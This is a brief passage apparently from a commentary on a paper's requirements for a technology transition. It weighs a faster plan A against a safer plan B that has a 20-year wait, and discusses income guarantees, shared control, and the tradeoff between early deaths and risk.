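These requirements are more useful for improving a plan than for choosing between finished ones. They suggest giving everyone in A a guaranteed income and a share of control, or paying for better medical care during B's 20-year wait. But the same paper also calls for rapid progress, so that people alive today can enjoy the benefits, and for great care over safety. A is faster and B is safer, and people who agree that speed and safety are both improvements can still disagree about how many early deaths to accept for a given reduction in risk.
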